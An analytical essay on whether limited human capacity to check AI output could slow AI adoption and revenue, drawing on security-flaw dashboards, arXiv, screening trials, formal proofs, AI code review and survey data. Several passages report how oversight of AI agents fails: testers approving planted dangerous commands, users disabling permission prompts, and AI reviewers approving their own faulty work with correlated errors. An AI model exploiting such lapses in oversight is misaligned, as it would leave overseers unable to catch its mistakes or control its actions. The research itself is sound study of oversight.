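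The comparison put the AI systems at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, while human programmers usually get feedback and try again. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. More reviewers would clear a queue of waiting patches faster, but they would not make a rejected patch acceptable. The result still shows that automated tests could not yet fully replace human review.

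### Security flaws waiting for a human

The clearest queue of AI output awaiting human review is in computer security. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, for flaws that attackers could exploit. Outside security firms reproduce each suspected flaw and write a report for the software's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count on an online dashboard.

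| Stage | Number as of 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without independent review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck took a harsher view of the project. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 217 fixed flaws, based on the public ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings. (Glasswing is Anthropic's wider programme for finding flaws with AI.) According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), the ledger contained another 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed.

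The 4,866 is a poor measure of how many reports maintainers have not had time to check, partly because of how fixes are counted. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, points out that the 217 fixes are only those marked "fixed" in the ledger, whereas Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a patch.

The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes between early September and early November. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, quoted a dashboard figure of 421 patches in September, and by November that figure had risen by 208. In May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. By November, they had patched 12% of a total three times as large. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data on software flaws,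 and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the success of its models.

Many reports are also recent. Anthropic added 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries between September and November. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw's details become public, and a serious flaw takes about two weeks to fix on average, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Some fixes never get a public notice, so outsiders may miss them.

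Fixing a flaw is also a different job from checking a report. A maintainer might confirm a flaw within an hour, spend a week writing the patch and then hold it for the next release. The ledger would list the flaw as reported but unfixed throughout. Maintainers had acknowledged 71% of the reports by November, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines acknowledgment only as having responded.

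Other reports take up a maintainer's time but will never lead to a patch, because there is nothing worth fixing. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he analysed, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor ones, Poireault reported.

The number of suspected flaws that the outside firms have not reviewed is a better measure of the checking queue. It was 31,590 on 2 November. Anthropic wrote in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on 8 October, that it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". By then it had found just over 29,000 suspected flaws and reviewed about 6,000. In the next three and a half weeks, Claude found almost 9,000 more, while the number reviewed rose by only a few hundred.

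Anthropic gives priority to the flaws it considers most serious, so it may never pay anyone to review the rest of this queue. The 94% rate of confirmed flaws may not apply to the unreviewed ones, because it covers only the 17% that the firms have reviewed. Claude also tends to overstate severity. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

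Anthropic responded to the bottleneck with a free service, described in its *OSS Scanner* (2026), that sends unreviewed reports straight to projects that ask for them, leaving those projects to do the checking. Anthropic acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle. According to KIberblick, Stenberg's project, curl, has since begun accepting low- and medium-severity reports only as public posts because of the "avalanche" arriving from all sources.

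This checking bottleneck has not led to less use of AI. Anthropic pays for the scanning itself, so the queue doesn't reduce its sales, and the models keep finding more flaws. The count leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find with Anthropic's models and patch in their own products. Those companies employ people to do the checking, and they may be coping better than volunteers.

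### A cap on scientific papers

Scientists post early versions of their papers on the website arXiv, where moderators check that each paper is suitable but do not referee it. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. From 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the cap a stopgap in response to AI and said moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

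Submissions rose anyway, by about 4% to a record 42,152 in October, according to the magazine Times Higher Education. The total might have been higher still without the cap, so the rise doesn't prove that the cap failed. A limit of two papers affects only the most prolific submitters, and co-authors can avoid it by taking turns to submit.

Here the difficulty is in checking, since posting a paper online takes almost no other work. Unlike the software company, arXiv tried to reduce submissions instead of letting more through unread. AI developers could lose money if paying customers did the same. But arXiv is not a customer cutting its AI budget, and a scientist who may submit only two papers can still use AI as much as before to write them. The submission figures also don't measure how long moderators take to handle each paper, so they cannot show how far behind the moderators were.

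### Breast screening with fewer readings

AI has reduced human checking in breast cancer screening. Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray image, or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination for risk, then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores.

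In the interim results, AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. At that rate, the same radiologists could read almost 1.8 times as many examinations. In the final results, which Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026, screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and it didn't cause more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which are often ones that screening missed, were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

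This evidence is stronger than that from the software studies because the researchers assigned the women at random and followed them long enough to count missed cancers. It shows that a machine can take over part of the checking without letting more errors through, at least when the task is narrow and the right answer eventually becomes known.

Coding agents increase the amount of work that somebody has to review, but AI did not add to the number of X-rays in the Swedish trial, which depended on how many women came for screening. The saving came largely from dropping the second reading, so a clinic where one radiologist already reads each examination would have much less to gain.

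## Three ways round the limit: machine checking, sampling and unchecked use

A company whose reviewers can't keep up with its AI drafts can have software or another AI system check the drafts, have people check a sample, or use them unread. In each case the company goes on buying AI, which is the main objection to the idea that limits on human checking could end the AI boom.

Software teams already use AI to check AI-written code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits from both answers.

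### Formal proof

The strictest kind of machine checking is formal proof. In the programming language Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the result as binary, since the proof either compiles or doesn't. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

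In autumn 2026 OpenAI gave a committee of five experts an AI-written proof, checked in Lean, that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The committee withheld the proof from the public while checking it. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, so the hard part was determining "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

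In early November the committee was comparing the definitions in the code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work, which Lean doesn't check.

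A wrong formal statement can look right. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a short example. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean as a statement about all natural numbers. But the natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would never accept a proof of it. However, Lean would accept a proof of a true statement that differed from the intended theorem, and only a reader could notice that mistake.

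Formal proof still saves a lot of human checking. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. According to Xena, the file with the formal statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, but only about 5,600 of them contain the crucial definitions, so an expert can concentrate on those to find out what Axiom proved.

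Few business tasks can be stated precisely enough for a machine to check, though. Nobody can express in code everything that the two sides of a supply agreement meant. Software comes closer, because a programmer can write a formal specification of what a program must do and use a tool to prove that the program does it. If AI writes the specification too, somebody has to check the specification instead.

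One shortcut is to have AI write the specification twice and compare the versions, but this fails when both are wrong in the same way. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured how often this happens. On one set of programming problems, 25% of pairs of wrong specifications had the same meaning, and on another, 10% did. Writing the two versions in different formal languages lowered these figures to 22% and 6%. When the two wrong versions differed in meaning, comparing them would have shown that something was wrong.

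### AI reviewers

For most work, machine checking means asking an AI model to read a draft and list its problems. How well this works depends partly on what counts as a problem.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compared the comments of eight leading models with the issues human reviewers had raised on 350 pull requests. The models found only 15–31% of those issues when they saw just the changed lines, and did worse when they also saw the surrounding code. The test favours people, because an AI reviewer gets no credit for finding a real fault the human reviewers missed.

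Models do better on faults that a tool can prove are real. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 pieces of their own code with proven security flaws and asked for a security review. The models recognised the flaws in 70 of them (79%), so a second look by the same model can catch flaws it has just introduced.

Some models check their own work much better than others. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models modernised old code and then judged whether the new version still behaved like the old one. In 262 cases the behaviour had changed, and the models approved 83 of these, or 32%. Five models missed almost none of their own errors, while five others missed between 20% and 100%. A model's skill at modernising code did not predict its skill at reviewing the result. A company would therefore have to test its AI reviewer separately, which would take some of the human time it hoped to save.

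AI reviewers also raise false alarms and can damage good work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that self-review improved the drafts of OpenAI's Codex but not those of Claude, and that reviewers sometimes broke working code while tidying it. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises research from 2024 in which AI critics caught more bugs than unaided people but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with an AI critic reported fewer of these false bugs than the critic did alone. Many companies seem to have people check AI reviews, since 74% of the people in Kerner's survey said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags.

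### Shared mistakes

Two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors will together miss only 9% if their misses are unrelated, but still 30% if they miss the same errors.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude, containing 150 deliberate errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another developer's model together found 56.7%. However, two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study was small, had one author and excluded some unreliable records.

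*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make especially similar mistakes, and so do the most accurate models. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong answers and the models picked among them at random, their choices would match 33% of the time.

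The problem extends beyond code. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. GPT-4o is an old model, but newer models' errors may not be more independent, because models' errors become more alike as their accuracy improves.

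These results support the warning by Catalini and colleagues that using AI to check AI can create false confidence. An AI reviewer that finds half the errors is still better than no reviewer, provided that the company doesn't treat its approval as proof that the work is sound.

### Checking a sample

A company can also have people check some of the items and judge the rest by them. If a share p of all items is faulty and a reviewer checks n items at random, the chance that none of them is faulty is:

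(1 − p)^n

If 1% of items are wrong, the chance that a sample of 100 contains no errors is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A reviewer who reads 100 items and finds nothing wrong therefore can't rule out an error rate of 1%.

| Error rate | Chance of missing every fault in 100 checks | Chance of missing every fault in 1,000 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 29 |
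| 1 in 100 | 37% | under 0.01% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 29,956 |

The number of checks needed depends on the error rate and hardly at all on the number of items. About 300 checks work as well for a million items as for ten thousand. The team of ten reviewers from the earlier example, which can check 120 items a day, would probably notice a 1% error rate within three days, even if the company's agents produced 60,000 items a day instead of 600. So AI output can grow without more reviewers being needed to detect common faults.

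But checking a sample can reveal a problem while leaving faults in the unchecked items. If about 100 of 10,000 items are faulty, a sample of 300 would contain about three of them. At $50 per fault, the other 97 would cost less than $5,000 in total. Reading the remaining 9,700 items would cost far more, so the company can fix the cause of the faults and accept the loss.

Sampling works badly when the costliest faults are too rare to appear in a sample of affordable size. Suppose a fault such as a missing liability clause in a large contract occurs once in 10,000 items and costs $5 million. A sample of 300 would have a 97% chance of missing it, yet the average loss would be $500 per item, compared with 50 cents for the common fault.

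The formula also holds only if reviewers recognise every fault. If they notice only half, the chance of finding no faults in 100 checks at a 1% error rate rises from 37% to 61%.

Faults that come in groups cause a different problem. Suppose an AI system mishandles every contract for one client in a hundred. A reviewer who reads ten contracts from each of ten clients has checked 100 contracts but only ten clients, and has a 90% chance of missing the fault. Drawing the 100 contracts at random from all clients would solve this. But a sample of last month's work can't reveal a fault introduced by this month's update to the AI model. Such a fault can also affect thousands of customers at once, so the losses arrive together.

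A company can direct its reviewers to the riskiest items instead of sampling at random, much as the Swedish breast-screening trial gave a second radiologist only the highest-scoring X-rays. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes go out without human review. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, a person checks that engineer's work until their record improves. Gill would send changes to payments, access rights and databases to an engineer who knows that part of the system. This approach depends on knowing where the risk is, but 68% of the survey's respondents said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need a closer look.

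### Output that nobody has read

Many people use AI output without checking it. *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, from the University of Melbourne, reports that 66% of employees surveyed said they relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy. The researchers, working with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to TechInformed. The figure doesn't measure how much of this unchecked use matters, since an employee who sent an unread meeting summary could count the same as one who sent an unread contract.

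*SWE-chat* (2026) examined real sessions with coding agents and found that in 41% of them the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the programmer saved. The share of such sessions grew from under 20% to over 50% in eight months. But programmers may still read this code, and in Kerner's survey 82% of respondents said that developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it.

That review is often shallow. In the same survey, 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Much of what companies record as human review may therefore be closer to unchecked use. *The Verification Shift* (Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, 2026) predicts this wherever companies reward reviewers mainly for speed.

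Coding agents also ask for permission before they run commands or change files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do exercise judgement when the question seems worth their time.

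A test gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. About 86% of the testers approved it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the figures to promote an automatic alternative.

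Some users skip approval altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. New users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users may have learned when they can trust the agent, or grown tired of the requests. Either way, the need for approval has not stopped them from using more AI.

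### Effects on AI investment

Machine checking replaces reviewers' hours with computing power. A company that has two models review another model's draft buys more computing per draft than a company that has a person review it. Several AI reviews generally catch more errors than one does, so a customer who wants fewer errors has a reason to buy even more computing.

Formal proof can also take a lot of computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the GPT-6 Astra model took a further 17 hours to formalise and verify OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The Xena post reports that its author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. That is still only one large server, so these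 examples show that machine checking adds to demand for computing, but not that it adds enough to fill a data centre. Many ordinary software tests use hardly any computing.

The larger effect of machine checking may be that customers can accept more drafts. In the earlier revenue example, developers needed $75 to cover their costs but earned only $50 if customers refused all uncheckable work. If machine checking raised the checkable share from 50% to 80%, they would earn $80.

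The checks themselves cost money, though. If they used more than $5 worth of computing and the developers gave them away, the developers would again fall short. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the extra tokens used by each automatic check on Claude Code's actions. Machine checking can therefore increase demand for chips without directly bringing in the revenue to pay for them, although a safer product may attract more subscribers.

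Sampling adds little to demand for computing, but it lets customers keep buying drafts. Unchecked use does the same and postpones the cost of errors. For example, a company might send out 10,000 unread contracts a year, of which 1% fail after three years at an average cost of $20,000. Each year's contracts would lead to $2 million in losses. By the time the first ones fail, the company would have sent out three years' worth, with losses of $6 million, and reading every new contract from then on would not reduce that amount.

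The company may still save money overall. If AI saves it $500 a contract, or $5 million a year, the savings more than cover a $2 million loss. Unchecked use threatens the boom only if the losses exceed the savings, or if many losses occur at once and frighten customers who have not yet lost anything. The second is more likely when companies use similar models, because they can discover the same fault at the same time.

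How customers respond to a limit on checking could prevent, delay or enlarge a correction. If machine checking becomes accurate enough, or the faults in unread work stay small and scattered, revenue can keep growing and this cause of a correction disappears. If the faults are serious and slow to appear, unchecked use keeps revenue up while the hyperscalers go on building. On Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2027, a year's delay could add another trillion dollars of data centres that depend partly on customers who may later cut back, and spending would fall further if they do.

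Most companies are poorly placed to notice these losses building up. In Kerner's survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisations tracked defects that got past review, while 30% said theirs tracked AI token use.

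## Stalled deployment and AI revenue

A company with more AI drafts than its staff can check may keep paying for them for months, because a subscription or a token costs the same whether the company relies on a draft, leaves it in a queue or deletes it. A checking bottleneck therefore reduces the developer's revenue only after the customer has worked out what it got for its money and decided to order less.

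### From queue to renewal

A hypothetical company has five lawyers who together can check twenty contracts a day. Each AI draft costs $30, and each contract that a lawyer approves saves the company $150 in drafting. In a trial, the company orders 15 drafts a day and the lawyers check them all, so every dollar spent on AI saves five dollars. The company then extends the system to two more departments and signs a one-year agreement for 60 drafts a day. The lawyers still check only twenty a day, and the other forty join a queue.

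| Stage | Drafts a day | Contracts checked a day | Savings | AI fees | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 15 | 15 | $2,250 | $450 | $1,800 |
| Limited rollout | 60 | 20 | $3,000 | $1,800 | $1,200 |
| After renewal | 20 | 20 | $3,000 | $600 | $2,400 |

The rollout quadruples the company's AI bill and cuts its net gain by a third. When the agreement runs out, the company renews for only the twenty drafts a day that its lawyers can check. The developer loses two-thirds of its income from this customer, although it still earns more than it did during the trial. If the developer rented enough computing power for 120 drafts a day because it expected the order to double, it now has a sixth of the income it planned for. If the company had sent out the other forty drafts unread, the developer would have kept earning $1,800 a day, at least until some of the contracts went wrong.

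The contract determines how late the cut comes. Businesses provide roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and much of it depends on how heavily they use its models. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes such revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". A customer on such terms can cut its use in any month. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already pulled back because of usage costs, and advises customers to resist long contracts. If many take that advice, disappointed customers will reduce AI revenue sooner than they did in the example.

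Developers' published revenue figures can hide a cut in AI use for longer. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI calculates its annualised revenue by adding income from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's metered use. If a company pays for 1,000 subscriptions but uses only 200, all 1,000 count towards that revenue until the company cancels the rest.

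Anthropic publishes a measure of how much existing customers spend, called net revenue retention. It is usually defined as:

net revenue retention = what last year's customers spend now ÷ what the same customers spent a year ago

Anthropic's figure was about 900% at the end of September (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Customers who had signed up by autumn 2025 were therefore spending about nine times as much a year later, even after subtracting those who had left, so few of them can have stalled early. But a customer that spent $1 million a month in September 2025, $12 million in June 2026 and $9 million in September 2026 would also have a figure of 900%, despite cutting its spending by a quarter over the summer.

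If deployment stalled, the largest accounts would matter most to revenue. Rijo reports that about 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million with Anthropic over the previous twelve months, and more than 1,900 had spent over $1 million.

### Weak returns among customers

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* in October 2026 that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology. He compared seven technology giants, including Microsoft and Nvidia, with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 share index. Profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker are rising at the seven and flat at the rest (Lichtenberg, *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, 2026). Margins are close to 10% at the 493 companies and approach 30% at the seven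 (Radar Digital, *Apollo economist questions AI's financial return in companies*, 2026).

Profit margins are a poor way to detect the effects of AI. Suppose a company with sales of $10 billion and a profit of $1 billion spends $20 million on AI and saves $60 million. Its margin rises from 10% to 10.4%, a change small enough for an ordinary shift in energy prices to hide. If its competitors make the same saving and they all cut their prices, margins won't change, even though AI has lowered costs. Other forces clearly affect these figures too. Slok (2026), in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, notes that margins in health care have halved since 2015, and most of that period came before ChatGPT.

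Slok's explanations for the missing payoff overlap only partly with a shortage of reviewers. According to The Decoder, he expects privacy requirements and the need to overhaul processes to delay the gains in regulated industries such as banking and pharmaceuticals. He adds, in a passage of the October note that appears in Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026), that business depends mostly on judgement and that AI does not understand accountability or trust. This resembles the argument about the lawyer who has to answer for a contract, but a company may want a person to take responsibility for a decision even when its reviewers have time to spare.

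Slok also wrote that mainstream companies were "pulling back" and had begun to see spending on tokens as a cost that reduces margins. That would be the last stage of the path from queue to renewal, when customers renew for less. But a June survey of 951 companies worldwide by the consultancy Bain suggests that many customers had seen disappointing returns and few had cut their spending. Nearly 40% of the companies that had measured their cost savings put them below 10%, although they had aimed for 11–20%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why the AI economy is like a bad dating app*. Even so, 90% of the companies surveyed were increasing their AI budgets.

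The mood may have changed between June and October, but it was already uneasy in June. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called companies' worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). A company can also raise its budget and still disappoint a developer that expected a larger increase.

Amy Webb, who runs a consultancy and speaks with more than 100 chief executives a year, told Lichtenberg that many of them describe being in "pilot purgatory". One of her clients had run 14 or 15 trials of AI systems since January, and none had led to wider use. Webb says this happens because companies often run trials without involving their legal and IT departments, so each new trial starts from nothing. The systems in those trials never produced enough output to overwhelm a reviewer, though some legal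 departments may have been too busy to take part, which would be a shortage of checking capacity at an earlier stage.

The research firm Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and weak risk controls (Stringham, 2026, *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*). The deadline is still a year away, and the forecast will be hard to check even then, since companies seldom announce dropping a project. Spending on agents has meanwhile grown enormously, which is compatible with the forecast. For example, if a company has ten projects with equal budgets, cancels four and triples its spending on the other six, its AI bill rises by 80%.

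A better-known figure, from a report by an MIT group called Project NANDA, is that 95% of organisations got no return from generative AI. *The GenAI Divide*, published in the summer of 2025, drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and a review of more than 300 publicly described AI projects. About 60% of organisations had looked at AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had tried one, and 5% had put one into use with a measurable benefit. About a quarter of the organisations that ran a trial therefore succeeded, and the 95% includes many that never ran one.

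The sample was small and far from random, and much of the evidence came from interviews rather than financial accounts. The group also develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it had an interest in finding that existing tools fell short. General chatbots did much better than specialised tools, and about 40% of organisations had deployed one. Any figure from early 2025 also describes AI systems that were far less capable than today's.

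### The obstacles companies name

In surveys, companies rarely name a shortage of reviewers as the main barrier to adopting AI. In IBM's *Global AI Adoption Index 2023*, IT professionals at large companies most often named a lack of AI skills (33%), followed by complex data (25%), ethical concerns (23%), difficulty in integrating AI with existing systems (22%) and price (21%). Trust ranked higher in *The GenAI Divide*, where interviewees rated worries about output quality as the second most common barrier, after unwillingness to adopt new tools.

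Both surveys predate the recent surge in AI output, and a company that has only tried AI on a small scale cannot have faced the review queue yet. In software, where companies have gone furthest with AI, review capacity did rank first in the survey CodeRabbit sponsored. Other industries could face the same problem later.

Survey respondents can also describe a shortage of reviewers as a different problem. A bank without enough people who can judge an AI system's credit decisions might report a lack of skills. A hospital that pays doctors overtime to read AI-written notes might report high costs. To distinguish reviewer shortages from other problems, researchers would need to ask how long AI output waits before somebody checks it.

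### What AI developers are earning

Anthropic's revenue would be hard to explain if deployment had stalled across the economy. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion between July and September 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. But quarterly revenue growth slowed from $6.8 billion (144%) in the second quarter to $5.4 billion (47%) in the third.

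Lower prices explain a little of this. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to Nolan, and without them growth would have been about 52%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points to models that users disliked, a strong rival from OpenAI and possibly a seasonal dip in use. Overworked reviewers could have contributed too, but Anthropic was short of computing power at the time and spent $5 billion on short-term computing agreements, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. Although some of that computing may have gone to research, a developer whose customers were cutting back would have had much less reason to pay the higher price.

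OpenAI is a more promising case for the oversight argument. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected. The plan must therefore have been around $62 billion. Revenue falling short of plan is the second step of the hypothesis, and here it happened at one of the two largest independent AI developers.

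The reported explanations have little to do with checking. The report that Forlini cites at least partly blames the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. One early tester did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, and Google's new Neon model has been gaining users. Customers who switch to a competitor are still using AI, and their money stays in the AI industry. OpenAI also sells subscriptions to consumers, whose spending is weak evidence about review queues at companies. Its revenue from businesses was growing fast until recently, with the annualised figure doubling in the third quarter.

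Landymore also reports that insiders attributed the flat revenue to customers who had not increased their spending, which fits a checking bottleneck better. Customers with a backlog of unread drafts would not spend more, but neither would customers who found the new model no better than the old one. Other developers' revenue would help to identify the cause. If OpenAI's competitors gained roughly what it failed to gain, competition is the more likely cause. If growth slowed at all the developers in the same months, the cause is probably something their customers share, such as limits on checking or tighter budgets. Anthropic's results for October to December will therefore be more informative than OpenAI's alone.

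Nvidia's sales are a weaker test of whether deployment has stalled than either developer's sales, because hyperscalers buy its chips to serve demand they expect in later years. The 84% rise in capital spending at the four largest spenders supports Nvidia's revenue whether or not anyone is reading the AI output produced on the chips it sold last year. Hyperscalers would cut their orders only after AI revenue disappointed them, so strong chip sales cannot rule out a stall that began this autumn.

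### Better work needs fewer reviews

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, offers some evidence about how much useful work each review can yield. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients once paid professionals to do, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded in 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

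At 2.5%, a customer who ordered such projects and checked every one would have to read 40 results to find one worth accepting, so hardly anyone would bother. At 21%, the customer would have to read about five, and at 41.3% between two and three. The same amount of checking would therefore yield more than sixteen times as much accepted work as a year earlier, an increase no company could have matched by hiring and training reviewers.

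This improvement weakens the case for a stall, but it also makes AI worth trying on work that nobody would have given it in 2025, so customers will order more of that work. If they order sixteen times as much, reviewers will be as busy as before, though their employer will get far more finished work. The remaining failures may also be harder to spot. Judges of the index can compare each result with a professional's version of the same project, but a paying customer has no such version.

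### Returns that come after reorganisation

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, sets out economists' standard explanation for why a powerful technology can spread for years without raising productivity. Companies have to redesign their work, retrain their staff and build new databases before they can make good use of a technology such as the computer. Official statistics miss most of this investment because it produces nothing that a company can sell. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, in the shape of a J.

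A company with 100 employees and sales of $20 million has a measured productivity of:

$20 million ÷ 100 = $200,000 per worker

Suppose ten of a company's 100 employees spend a year redesigning how it handles contracts. Sales fall to $18 million, and measured productivity drops by 10%, to $180,000 per worker. If the new process is worth $3 million, the company has actually produced $21 million, or $210,000 per worker. The next year, all 100 employees do their usual jobs, and the new process lifts sales to $23 million. Measured productivity jumps to $230,000 per worker, partly because of the redesign work, which the previous year's figure left out.

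When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors added the missing investment in computers and software to the American figures, productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure. The flat margins Slok reported could therefore be the bottom of the J-curve. Slok raised this possibility in February but left the question open (Fortune, 2026).

Bain's survey fits this explanation fairly well, since a company that expects to profit later has a reason to raise its AI budget after a poor year. But a company that only fears falling behind would do the same. The J-curve also offers investors limited comfort, because computers took decades to show their full effect and a hyperscaler has to earn back the price of a server in about six years. The boom could end in a correction while companies are still reorganising, even if they have all the reviewers they need.

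### Institutions that set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of this transformation more than progress in AI will. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

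Kapoor and his co-authors use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. They treat this as a problem to work on, such as by testing drugs in computer simulations or changing how regulators operate. They also mention bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars. A ban doesn't depend on a shortage of reviewers, since it applies even to advice that a lawyer would quickly approve.

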